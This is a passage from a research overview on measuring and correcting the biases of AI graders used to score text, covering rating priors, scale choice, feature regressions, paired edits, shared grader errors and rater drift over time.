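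The probabilities a grader assigns to scores depend on the prompt. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring, the typical spread of its probabilities for one answer fell from 10% of the scale's length to 4%. A prior measured without reasoning may therefore not describe a grader that reasons first. Some models also can't be measured this way. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prometheus, a model trained specifically to grade, did not follow prompts that asked for a score alone.

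To isolate the prior, we have to remove the work being graded. An older method, contextual calibration, replaces it with meaningless text such as "N/A" and records the probability the grader gives each score. But "N/A" is a bad answer, so a low score may be a correct judgment rather than a habit.

In August 2026, Asato and colleagues proposed asking the grader for a random number instead. Their method has four steps:

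1. ChatGPT writes 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the scoring range, and the researchers keep the ten with the most predictable wording.
2. For each request, they record the probability of each permitted score, rescale these to add up to 1, and average them over the ten requests.
3. They compare the averages with an even distribution: B(s) = log(even share) − log(average probability of s).
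4. When the model grades real work, they add λ × B(s) to its raw value for each score s before converting these values to probabilities. They choose λ, between 0.1 and 1, using items with human scores.

Suppose a model picks 5 on a 1–5 scale 40% of the time. An even share would be 20%, so B(5) is ln(0.20/0.40), or −0.69. With λ at 1, the correction halves the weight of a 5 relative to a score the model picks 20% of the time. In Bayes' rule, this amounts to dividing out the measured prior. A second version of the method puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number.

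Asato and colleagues tested five open models with 7–14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma 2 favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral tended to pick 1. Adding the grading instructions changed these preferences considerably, so a model doesn't have one prior for all tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

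| Task | No correction | "N/A" | Random number | Random number with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity comes from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with the last method. The other four models gained 0.02 on average. The method did more to bring scores closer to people's than to raise correlation. On coherence, it reduced the squared error of all five models, from an average of 2.15 to 1.02.

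The method failed on helpfulness. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while people most often gave a 4. But the models seldom picked 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3s even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. The rubric may also have contributed, because it reserves a 4 for answers that address the request "perfectly and comprehensively". A grader that applies those words literally will give many good answers a 3 without favouring the number itself, a habit that asking for random numbers can't detect.

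Dividing out the grader's prior also leaves it with an even prior, which may differ from that of human raters. If people give mostly 4s, the corrected grader's prior still puts too little weight on 4s. One way to check any measured prior is to test whether it predicts the grader's offset on human-scored items.

### Favourite numbers and alignment training

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced the clustering of scores on favourite numbers to alignment training (also called post-training). They compared four base models of 7–8 billion parameters with their aligned versions. The models scored translations, grammatical corrections and word difficulty on a scale from 0 to 9, and each item's score was the average of ten runs.

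The aligned models' scores often clustered around 8, even where the human scores were distributed quite differently. Sato and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and higher when most scores sit close to one value and a few are far away. On English–German translations, alignment raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.3 to 128 and of Mistral's from 0.4 to 53. The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5.

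The effect was less general than these figures suggest. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar but in only 15 of the 28 on translation, and 12 of those 15 involved Gemma or Mistral. Kurtosis can also be low even when ratings cluster, as when a grader gives only 2s and 8s. Base models follow instructions poorly, so some of the variety in their ratings may be random. The developers don't disclose all their training methods and data, so the study can't show which part of alignment training is responsible.

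Alignment still improved the graders overall, raising correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. The four exceptions all involved Gemma, on the four language pairs where its scores clustered most. A grader that gives almost everything an 8 can barely rank the work, so a strong enough rating habit can be mistaken for a poor standard of quality.

Sato and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first, raising the temperature, reduced the clustering, but correlation with human scores was highest at the models' default settings. The second, distribution calibration, gives more weight to scores that the grader uses less often than people do, and less weight to scores it uses more often. The third changed the range of scores in the prompt. The table shows the correlations with human scores.

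| | Gemma | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 0–9 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Translation, 0–9 with distribution calibration | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Translation, 1–5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Translation, 1–100 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Grammar, 0–9 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Grammar, 0–9 with distribution calibration | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
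| Grammar, 1–5 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Grammar, 1–100 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

They conclude that changing the range works best, but this depends on choosing the best range for each model and task. Switching every grader from 0–9 to 1–5 would have raised the correlation in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four. Distribution calibration also raised it in four and lowered it in four, counting changes too small to show in the table. They also picked the best range using the same items that produced these figures, which favours changing the range.

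### Choosing a scale

A finer scale can show whether a grader's ties hide real distinctions. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models score chatbot answers one at a time, using 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one answer. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in 42% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%. On a 1–10 scale, these shares fell to 27% and 34%. In about 72% of Llama's net reduction in ties, the answer GPT-4 preferred now scored higher, compared with 49% for InternLM, which is no better than chance. The 1–5 scale had hidden some of Llama's ability to tell the answers apart, but InternLM's ties hid no useful distinctions.

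*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the scores of 12 graduate students and six models on 150 items from six benchmarks. Everyone used three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could give fractions. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average AI score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure of agreement falls when one side scores higher overall. The scale with the highest agreement varied by task, and was 0–10 for MT-Bench and 0–100 for sentence similarity.

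These results don't show that the AI graders' habits caused the difference, because the people changed scales too. Between 0–5 and 0–10, the models' agreement with the six men fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while their agreement with the six women fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The same AI scores were compared with both groups, so the men's scores must explain the larger fall. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10 than on 0–5. A cleaner test would keep one set of human scores and change only the AI grader's scale.

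A new scale can also change a grader's judgments. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 across the six models on moral choices, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that shortfall is noise, because the models ran at temperature 1. Scoring the same items twice on one scale would measure that noise. If a grader's scores agree less across scales than across repeated runs on one scale, changing the scale affects more than its rating habits.

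### What worked examples teach

Mukherjee and colleagues compared rescaling with worked examples on the health advice in Indian languages. They started with a trained version of Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion parameters, whose scores correlated at 0.136 with people's. Rescaling it on human-scored anchor items gave these correlations on the remaining items:

| Anchor items | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
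|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

With fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval included zero. A trained version of the same model reached 0.184 with three human-scored examples in its prompt.

Linear rescaling normally leaves a correlation unchanged, but this correlation pools four criteria, each rescaled with its own fitted line. When the true correlation is about 0.13, a line fitted to ten items has a negative slope about a third of the time, which reverses the ranking on that criterion. The 40-anchor limit therefore applies to graders that barely agree with people. Sunkavalli's essay graders, with correlations around 0.5, benefited from a constant shift based on only ten anchors.

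Including examples in the prompt also helped, without any training. It raised the original Sarvam-M from 0.106 to 0.184 and Gemma 3 from 0.124 to 0.166, but Aya Expanse only from 0.011 to 0.019. The prompts used up to three examples for each language and criterion, or at most 36 ratings in all, compared with the 160 ratings in a set of forty anchors scored on four criteria.

An example with a human score shows both what people value and which scores they use, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had been missing a convention. Across the three models, examples raised the average correlation from 0.08 to 0.12 and the spread of scores from 32% to 62% of the human spread. Mukherjee and colleagues split the change in each model's scores into parts and found that, on average, only about 1% of it was movement towards the human scores. Most of the rest was a stretching of the model's original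 scores or change unrelated to either set of scores.

A control experiment could separate the two lessons by giving each to the grader alone.

| Added to the prompt | If the problem is scale use | If the problem is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| How often people give each score, with no examples | Offset and spread improve | Ranking stays wrong |
| Pairs of answers marked with the one people prefer, with no scores | Little change | Ranking improves |
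| Answers with their human scores | Offset and spread improve | Ranking improves |
| The same pairs with no preference marked | Little change | Little change |

The last row checks whether simply seeing more answers affects the scores. Shuffling the human scores among the examples would be a poor control because it would teach the grader a false standard.

The choice of examples can affect the results, so each prompt should be tested with several sets of them. The test items should be human-scored and should not appear in any of the prompts. With 400 test items, a correlation near 0.15 is uncertain by about 0.10 either way. Using the same items for every prompt makes smaller differences between prompts easier to detect.

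### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a similar problem when people in different countries use the same answer options differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases that every respondent rates. In one set, everyone described lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win, while Moses can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to act, on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Alison's situation is the same for every respondent, so differences in how they rate her reveal differences in how they use the scale.

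*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a test of it on eyesight ratings. People in China rated their own sight higher than people in Slovakia did, but the Slovaks did better on an eye chart. Correcting the ratings with vignettes gave the same order as the chart.

For AI graders, the vignettes would be fixed pieces of work that every person and grader scores alongside ordinary work. Suppose a person gives 2 to a weak vignette, 4 to a strong one and 3 to an essay, while a severe grader gives them 1, 3 and 2. Both place the essay between the two vignettes, so they agree about it once we allow for how each uses the scale.

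The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for ordinary work. Vignette equivalence means that all raters see the same level of quality in each vignette, apart from random error, and judge it on the same single dimension.

A different standard of quality breaks vignette equivalence. Suppose the weak case is fluent but wrong, the strong case is correct but clumsy, and people give them 2 and 4. A grader that strongly favours fluency might give them 4 and 3, and the reversed order would reveal the problem. A grader with a milder preference might give 3 and 4, which looks like leniency towards weak work. The correction would then lower its scores for all weak work, including clumsy wrong answers that it had scored correctly.

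Response consistency fails if the grader treats short, invented cases differently from real work. The correction subtracts the severity measured on the vignettes from the severity on ordinary work. If a grader is 0.9 points too severe on essays and 0.6 on the vignettes, the correction leaves an error of 0.3. If the same grader is instead 0.2 points too lenient on the vignettes, the error grows to 1.1. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that the correction usually helps because the same person, with the same biases, gives both ratings. That is less certain for a language model, whose severity can change with the prompt, so the correction needs checking on human-scored essays.

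King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes and recommend presenting them in random order. Vignettes work best when they are spread evenly over the range of quality in the ordinary work, because extreme ones provide little information. An AI grader should score each vignette in a separate prompt, so that it can't just spread them across the scale.

It would also help to use two sets of cases. Cases in the first set would differ in overall quality but be equally fluent, so that differences in fluency could not distort the measurement of scale use. Cases in the second would differ in fluency but be equally good by people's standards. If the grader's scores differ from people's only by a constant amount on the first set, but are higher for the more fluent cases in the second, adjusting its scale won't remove the disagreement.

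## Finding out what the grader rewards differently

If a grader still falls well short of the human baseline after its scale has been corrected and its noise averaged out, it probably has a different standard. This is of little use until we know which features of the work the grader credits or penalises differently. A regression on existing scores can suggest which features matter, and editing the work to change only one feature can then confirm it.

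### Regressing the disagreement on features

The regression predicts the human score from the grader's score and some measurable features of each item:

human score = a + b × grader's score + c₁ × length + c₂ × formatting + …

Topic, source and criterion are coded as yes-or-no features. The constants a and b correct the scale. If c₁ is positive, people scored longer items higher than shorter items that the grader had given the same score.

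Regressing the raw error on length can't reliably distinguish a different standard from scale compression. In the essay study by Rangel and Davalos, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than people did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. But the average human score rose from 1.88 to 4.07 between those two groups, so a grader that only compressed the scale would show the same pattern. A better test is to hold the typical model's score constant. With that control, length still had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

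Noise can also produce such a result. Suppose people's scores equal true quality, which has a correlation of 0.7 with length, and a grader's scores are unbiased but contain noise with the same variance as quality. With scores measured in standard deviations of quality, and length in its own standard deviations, the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.46, because length helps predict quality when the grader's score is noisy. If the noise differs from run to run, averaging ten runs reduces the coefficient to 0.11.

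The coefficients can also change with the topic. When Rangel and Davalos fitted their formula to six essay topics and applied it to a seventh, it usually worked well. But on essays about car-free cities, the formula that included length agreed with people less than the best model's uncorrected scores did.

### The Bridge model

Maia Polo and colleagues developed a fuller version of this regression, called Bridge. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score for people, Z_h, which people compare with their thresholds α:

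log-odds that a person gives score k or higher = Z_h − α_k

The grader has its own thresholds, η, and its own hidden score:

Z_g = β × Z_h + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + …

The thresholds and β describe how the grader uses the scale. Each γ measures how much more or less credit the grader gives a feature than people do. Suppose β is 1 and γ for length is −0.4 per standard deviation. If people consider two answers equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the grader's odds of giving any particular score or higher are a third lower for the longer answer.

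Nobody can observe Z_h, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. They find the probability that the grader gives each score, either from the model's own probabilities or by running it 50 times.
2. They find the values of Z_g and η that best reproduce those probabilities. For a pass-or-fail grader, Z_g is simply the log-odds of a pass.
3. They rearrange the second equation to give Z_h = (Z_g − γ₁ × feature₁ − …) / β, substitute this into the first, and choose the α, β and γ values that make the actual human ratings most probable.

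The 95% interval for each coefficient is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With dozens of features, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so the researchers also adjust the significance tests for the number of features.

They applied Bridge to six graders: three OpenAI models, Llama 3.1 8B, and two models trained to grade, Selene and Prometheus. The data were about 2,800 answers from BigGen Bench, scored on five levels, and 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features and merged the closely correlated ones. A negative coefficient means people gave the feature more credit than the grader did.

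| Benchmark | Feature | Coefficients | Graders with a significant difference (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGen Bench | Length | −0.83 to −0.39 | 6 |
| BigGen Bench | Positive sentiment | −0.31 to −0.12 | 5 |
| BigGen Bench | Writing quality | −0.38 to −0.02 | 3 |
| BigGen Bench | Blocks of code | 0.07 to 0.22 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | 6 |
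| Chatbot Arena | Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | 6 |

All six graders gave less credit for length than people did on both benchmarks. On technical questions from Chatbot Arena, none of the differences was significant, though splitting the data left fewer items to test.

The sizes of the coefficients are hard to compare between graders because each is in the grader's own units. Length, for example, has a coefficient of −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1. Dividing by β would put them on the human scale. Bridge also has no term for disagreement that the features don't explain. If a grader differs from people in such ways, features that people like can get negative coefficients for the same reason that length did in the noisy example. The intervals for the three graders that were run 50 times are even less certain, because the theory behind the intervals requires many more runs per item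 than there are items.

Maia Polo and colleagues describe the coefficients as associations, not causes. They also found that a version of Bridge with no features, which corrects only the scale, produced most of the improvement in predicting human ratings.

### Changing one feature at a time

A paired edit changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. The grader and several people then choose between the two versions. If the grader prefers the edited version much more often than people do, it gives that feature more credit.

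Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The graders were three general-purpose models and four reward models, which score answers during the training of other AI systems.

An AI model made the edits, and rewriting can change more than the intended feature. The researchers therefore used a method from *RATE* (2024), in which the model rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing the first with the original, should cancel out the side effects they share.

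The models preferred lists to prose in 89.5% of pairs, and people usually preferred lists too. Without the human votes, the models' preference would have looked like a serious bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The general-purpose models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

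*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI graders chose it 73–97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. With only 30 pairs, chance could explain the smallest of the four graders' gaps from the human average, but not the largest. The result fits Bridge's finding that graders give bold text too much credit.

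The two kinds of evidence on length seem to conflict, but both can be true. When Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Bridge found that graders gave length less credit than people did. Longer answers usually say more, while padding adds only words, so a grader could undervalue the extra content and still prefer padded answers. As a check, Soumik cut some answers short, leaving them incomplete, and all five graders preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

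### When the grader relies on where an answer came from

A grader's rating prior may depend on the source of an answer, with lower odds of "good" for AI-written answers than for human ones. Suppose people's prior odds of "good" are 1 for every answer, while the grader's are 1 for human answers and 0.25 for AI answers. Both assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to the evidence about an AI answer and 1.5 to the evidence about a human answer. By Bayes' rule, people then give the AI answer a 0.75 probability of being good and the human answer 0.60. The grader gives them 0.43 and 0.60, which reverses their order.

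The gap in log-odds is constant within each source, at 0 for human answers and 1.39 for AI answers, so one correction per source would remove what looks like a different standard.

The test changes the stated source of each answer but not its text. The grader scores every answer once labelled as human-written, once labelled as AI-written and once with no label. If the grader's prior depends on the source, changing the label should move its log-odds by about the same amount on every answer. If changing the label doesn't change the scores but editing the style does, the grader is responding to the text.

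A grader can also infer the source from the style when no source is stated. To detect this, one can edit the style and compare the effect on ratings with and without a stated source. If the effect mostly disappears when the source is stated, the grader was using style to infer the source. If it remains, the grader rewards the style itself. This test works only if the grader treats the stated source as correct.

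Existing scores can't replace this experiment. Rao and Callison-Burch used answers to everyday questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users, that people had rated for amount of information, formality and factual accuracy. A rule based only on each answer's source predicted 68.1% of the human labels, compared with 61.1% for always guessing the most common label for each criterion. None of the AI graders matched the labels significantly more often than the source-only rule, even though they read the answers.

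The raters didn't necessarily judge by source, because ChatGPT's answers may have been more formal and more detailed. The rule also did worst on factual accuracy (56.7%). The graders probably picked up differences that the source doesn't reveal, since their average weighted kappas were 0.43–0.51, compared with 0.28 for the rule.

Human raters can also have expectations that depend on an essay's source. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three raters scored 24 AI essays and six student essays in Korean, guessing the source of each as they went. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100. Two of the 16 criteria, spelling norms and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. A general belief that AI writes better would probably have spread the gap more evenly, but ruling it out would require having the same essays scored under different source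 labels.

### Why graders repeat one another's errors

When several AI graders agree against a human score, the person may still be right, because the graders may share the same errors. Suppose three pass-or-fail graders are each right 80% of the time on a set that is half good. A unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same errors, because the second and third graders then add no information.

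Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI graders' errors are far from independent. On all seven sets of work scored on ordered levels, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On essays by learners of English, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and labels.

They then took the classifier Jev's 12 most confident errors on each set, 84 in all, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The researchers estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

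An "error" here is any departure from the human label, and some labels are doubtful. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But human disagreement can't explain the result on a set of health answers, where physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items and the models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

Agreement among graders is therefore no evidence that they are correct, because a shared mistake would produce the same agreement. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same problem in Indian languages. Graders agreed with one another about whether an answer's language was acceptable as closely as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging the graders moved the result toward their shared view rather than the human one.

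Agreement between graders can still help identify the better ones. Across the 18 open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study, those that agreed more with the other models also tended to agree more with people (rank correlation 0.93). But the median score of the best three models did no better than the best model alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the graders share errors because people follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state. In the rubric for the learners' essays, a grammar score of 3 means "some errors". Trained raters had learned how many errors to expect from English learners in grades 8 to 12, but the graders had only the rubric's wording. The graders matched people on at most 19% of grammar scores, while the two raters matched each other on 50%. The graders came much closer on cohesion, where the rubric's levels describe devices a reader can point to, such as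 transitional phrases.

In another set, one criterion was whether a chatbot's reply used a given fact well. No fact was given for 18 of the replies. People passed all 18, while Jev failed 16 of them. Failing them is arguably more faithful to the criterion's wording.

This account is exploratory, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the graders' errors and ran no experiment to test them. The Decider doesn't fit the account well, since it was given the same essay rubric without examples and matched people almost as often as people matched one another. The graders may instead share habits from training, or a tendency to avoid top scores. The researchers propose adding example essays for each level and rewriting the grammar scale so that it describes visible features. They also suggest giving the same rubric to untrained people. If those people score like the AI graders,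 a missing convention is the likely cause.

### Overrated search results

Evaluations of search engines often score how relevant each passage is to a query. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on this task, using a scale from 0 to 3. The models scored 45–67% of passages higher than the assessors did and only 5–12% lower. Each model's scores were, on average, between 0.46 and 0.90 points above the assessors'. From these figures alone, the models appear simply lenient, which shifting their scores or changing the thresholds would correct.

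Comparing passages in pairs tests the leniency explanation, because leniency towards every passage shouldn't affect which one wins. Yu and colleagues showed models each pair in both orders. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4–10% of pairs, which seems to support leniency, but their choice changed with the order in another 24–45%. If each of those pairs counts as one right and one wrong choice, the models picked the better passage only about 72–77% of the time. Correcting the scale for leniency would therefore leave many passages ranked incorrectly.

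Edits showed part of the reason. The researchers took passages that both people and the model had scored as irrelevant and added one sentence at the start:

- A sentence that answered the query without using its words usually raised the score to 1 or 2, and rarely to 3.
- A sentence that listed the query's words but said nothing about the subject raised Gemma's scores about as much as a real answer did, while Qwen mostly stayed at 0.
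- The query itself, with no answer, led Gemma to give most of the passages a 3. Mistral and Qwen were more resistant.

Repeating a question doesn't answer it, so Gemma's response to the last edit is good evidence of a different standard. Other edits are harder to interpret. Summarising a passage lowered its score, but only an AI model had checked that the meaning was unchanged, and people might also have preferred the fuller version. Scores that start at 0 can only go up, so adding an unrelated sentence would be a useful control.

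The models are therefore best classified as mixed. They are lenient, sensitive to order and, especially in Gemma's case, too generous to passages that share words with the query. Subtracting a constant would correct the average score, but a passage full of the query's words would still outrank a better one.

### Deciding who is right

None of these methods shows whose standard is better. A positive coefficient for bold text could mean that graders overvalue it or that people undervalue it.

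The most direct approach is to have experts score the work from the rubric before they see either existing score. They shouldn't know who wrote the work or which score came from a person and which from the AI grader. If we pick the items with the largest disagreements, regression to the mean will tend to bring the new scores closer to the AI grader's, even if the grader's standard is worse. It is safer to choose items by the feature in question, such as long and short essays, and to include some on which people and the grader agreed.

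Written reasons can help the experts see what is in dispute. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), human reviewers of research papers lowered scores for limited practical impact or international significance more often than AI reviewers did. The AI reviewers concentrated on weak methods, small amounts of evidence and results that might not apply elsewhere. An expert panel could decide which of these concerns the rubric covers. But a stated reason may not have produced the score, so it still needs an edit test.

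Items with checkable answers can settle some disputes without experts. One can plant a factual error in a good answer, or remove a required step, and see which graders detect the flaw. This works well for accuracy and completeness, but is of little use for judging whether a grader is right about creativity or depth.

Human raters' known biases should also be considered. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an AI scorer on answers in which spelling was irrelevant to the skill being measured. Misspellings noticeably changed its scores only when more than 30% of characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies had found that they made a large difference to people's scores. People can also let their overall impression of an answer determine how they score a specific quality. In one set of chatbot answers used by Rao and Callison-Burch, human scores for factual correctness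 correlated at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A grader that checked the facts could easily disagree with such scores.

The human standard is most justified when the purpose is to serve or predict people. If users find an answer dull, a grader that rates it as engaging is wrong for that purpose, however carefully it follows the rubric. Unstated conventions can also be reasonable. A teacher who allows for learners' mistakes is applying knowledge that the rubric's author probably took for granted. The remedy is to write the convention down or show the grader examples.

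The case for an AI grader's standard is strongest when everyone has agreed to a rubric and human raters depart from it. Rangel and Davalos could match human agreement only by adding essay length to the formula, but they advise against using length for important decisions. They point out that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. Training those models to imitate people would teach them to reward length as well.

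The same grader might be right to ignore spelling in a science answer but wrong to prefer bullet points, so it makes sense to correct only the preferences that the experts reject. If the experts still disagree, the rubric probably allows both readings, and someone has to choose one before either set of scores can count as correct.

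## When scores move over time: drifting graders or changed work

Suppose an AI grader gives student essays an average of 70 in March and 62 in June. The June essays may be weaker, the grader may have become stricter, or it may now apply different standards of quality. The grader can change even if the prompt stays the same, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

Large testing programmes face the same problem with human raters. Their remedy, trend scoring, is to score some of the March papers again in June. Suppose the March essays average 64 this time:

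| | Scored in March | Scored in June |
|---|---|---|
| March essays | 70 | 64 |
| June essays | – | 62 |

The March essays haven't changed, so the 6-point fall in their score, from 70 to 64, is due to the grader. The June grader gave both scores in the right-hand column, so the remaining 2-point fall is due to the work.

### The assumption behind the subtraction

The subtraction is right only if the grader's change affects both batches equally. Suppose the June version takes 4 points off every essay and another 10 off essays with bullet points. If 20% of the March essays have bullet points, their average falls by 6, as in the table. If 60% of the June essays have them, their average falls by 10, from the 72 that the March version would have given to 62. The work improved by 2 points, but the subtraction shows a decline of 2.

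With an AI grader, we can check this by having the March version score the June essays, which fills the empty cell. An average of 68 would confirm the subtraction, and 72 would contradict it. We can't do this with human raters because they can't return to their March habits. The check requires access to the old version, which providers can withdraw. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay audit. Anyone who grades with an open-weight model can keep a copy.

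The rescored essays also show whether the judgment standard has changed. If only severity moved, the March essays will be in the same order as before, apart from noise. Running each version twice measures that noise. Suppose two runs of the March version correlate at 0.90 and two runs of the June version at 0.80. If both versions apply the same standard, a March run and a June run should correlate at about √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.85. A correlation of 0.65 would mean that the June version ranks the essays differently.

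### Choosing which papers to rescore

Raters can seem to drift if we choose the wrong mix of papers to rescore. Suppose 80 of 100 papers deserve a 2 and 20 deserve a 1, and raters give the wrong score 10% of the time in both March and June. In March, 26 papers get a 1, but eight of those deserve a 2. If we rescore equal numbers of papers with each March score in June, their average rises from 1.50 to 1.61, and the raters seem to have become more lenient. If we choose papers in proportion to the March scores, the average is 1.74 both times.

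Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem on scales with two to five possible scores. The usual paired test was reliable when the rescored papers matched the original mix of scores, but it indicated drift far too often when each score had the same number of papers. But rescoring extra papers with rare scores gives supervisors enough examples to see what raters are getting wrong. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress chooses some papers each way.

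The solution is to compare the new June scores with second scores from March, which many programmes have because a second rater scores some of the papers. The comparison is made separately for each first score, so papers that first received a 1 are compared only with each other. In the example, these papers average 1.35 on a second reading in either month, so the false drift disappears. In the simulations, this method's average false-alarm rate was at most 2.2%, however the papers were chosen. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issue arises when comparing two versions of an automated scoring engine. In that case, a second run of the old version can supply the second scores.

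### How human raters drift

When people score for days or weeks, analysts can also look for rater drift in the ordinary scores, without rescoring anything, by extending the many-facet Rasch model to give each rater a separate severity for each period. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* points out that this shows how each rater's severity changes, but not why. Analysts also need a way to tell a stricter period from a weaker batch of work. Exam papers all exist before scoring starts, so organisers can shuffle them to make each period's papers equally good on average. They can't do this when scoring a chatbot over several months, because its later answers don't exist yet when scoring starts.

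Raters can drift in ways other than severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, also modelled raters who increasingly favour the middle or the ends of the scale, raters influenced by early or recent impressions, and raters affected by practice or fatigue. On simulated scores, their methods identified most of these raters when the effects were at least moderate. Practice and fatigue were harder to detect, and the chance of finding a rater affected by them exceeded 50% only when the effect was very large.

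Real raters show several of these patterns. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severities in five successive periods of scoring an exam essay and found that raters drifted towards the average. Regression to the mean probably explains some of this. Convergence doesn't show whether the average is moving. They gave feedback on drift to the leaders of each table of raters, who passed it on. They planned to compare these raters with a control group, but the comparison failed, probably because the leaders let the feedback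 influence both groups. The study therefore can't show whether feedback reduces drift.

Accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small photographs. One improved over the first few images, made almost no mistakes for most of the session, then got worse in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker because the drift was clear, so the case doesn't show what is typical.

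The order of the work can matter too. In the dynamic model by Mignemi and colleagues, a rater's severity towards one piece of work depends on the piece before it:

extra severity now = ρ × quality of the previous piece + random variation

If a rater's ρ is 0.2, the rater grades an essay 0.4 logits more severely on average when the previous essay had a quality of 2. A negative ρ means that good work makes the rater more lenient on the next essay. The model also lets raters' ability to tell good work from bad change smoothly with position in the sequence, for example improving as they warm up and declining as they tire. It has no term for a gradual change in a rater's overall severity, so this model complements the one with separate periods but doesn't replace it.

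An AI grader that scores each essay in a fresh prompt can't tire or compare an essay with the previous one. If it scores a whole batch in one prompt, earlier essays can affect later scores. Apart from these batch effects, the main source of drift is an update to the grader, which can suddenly change every score.

### Five updates to essay graders

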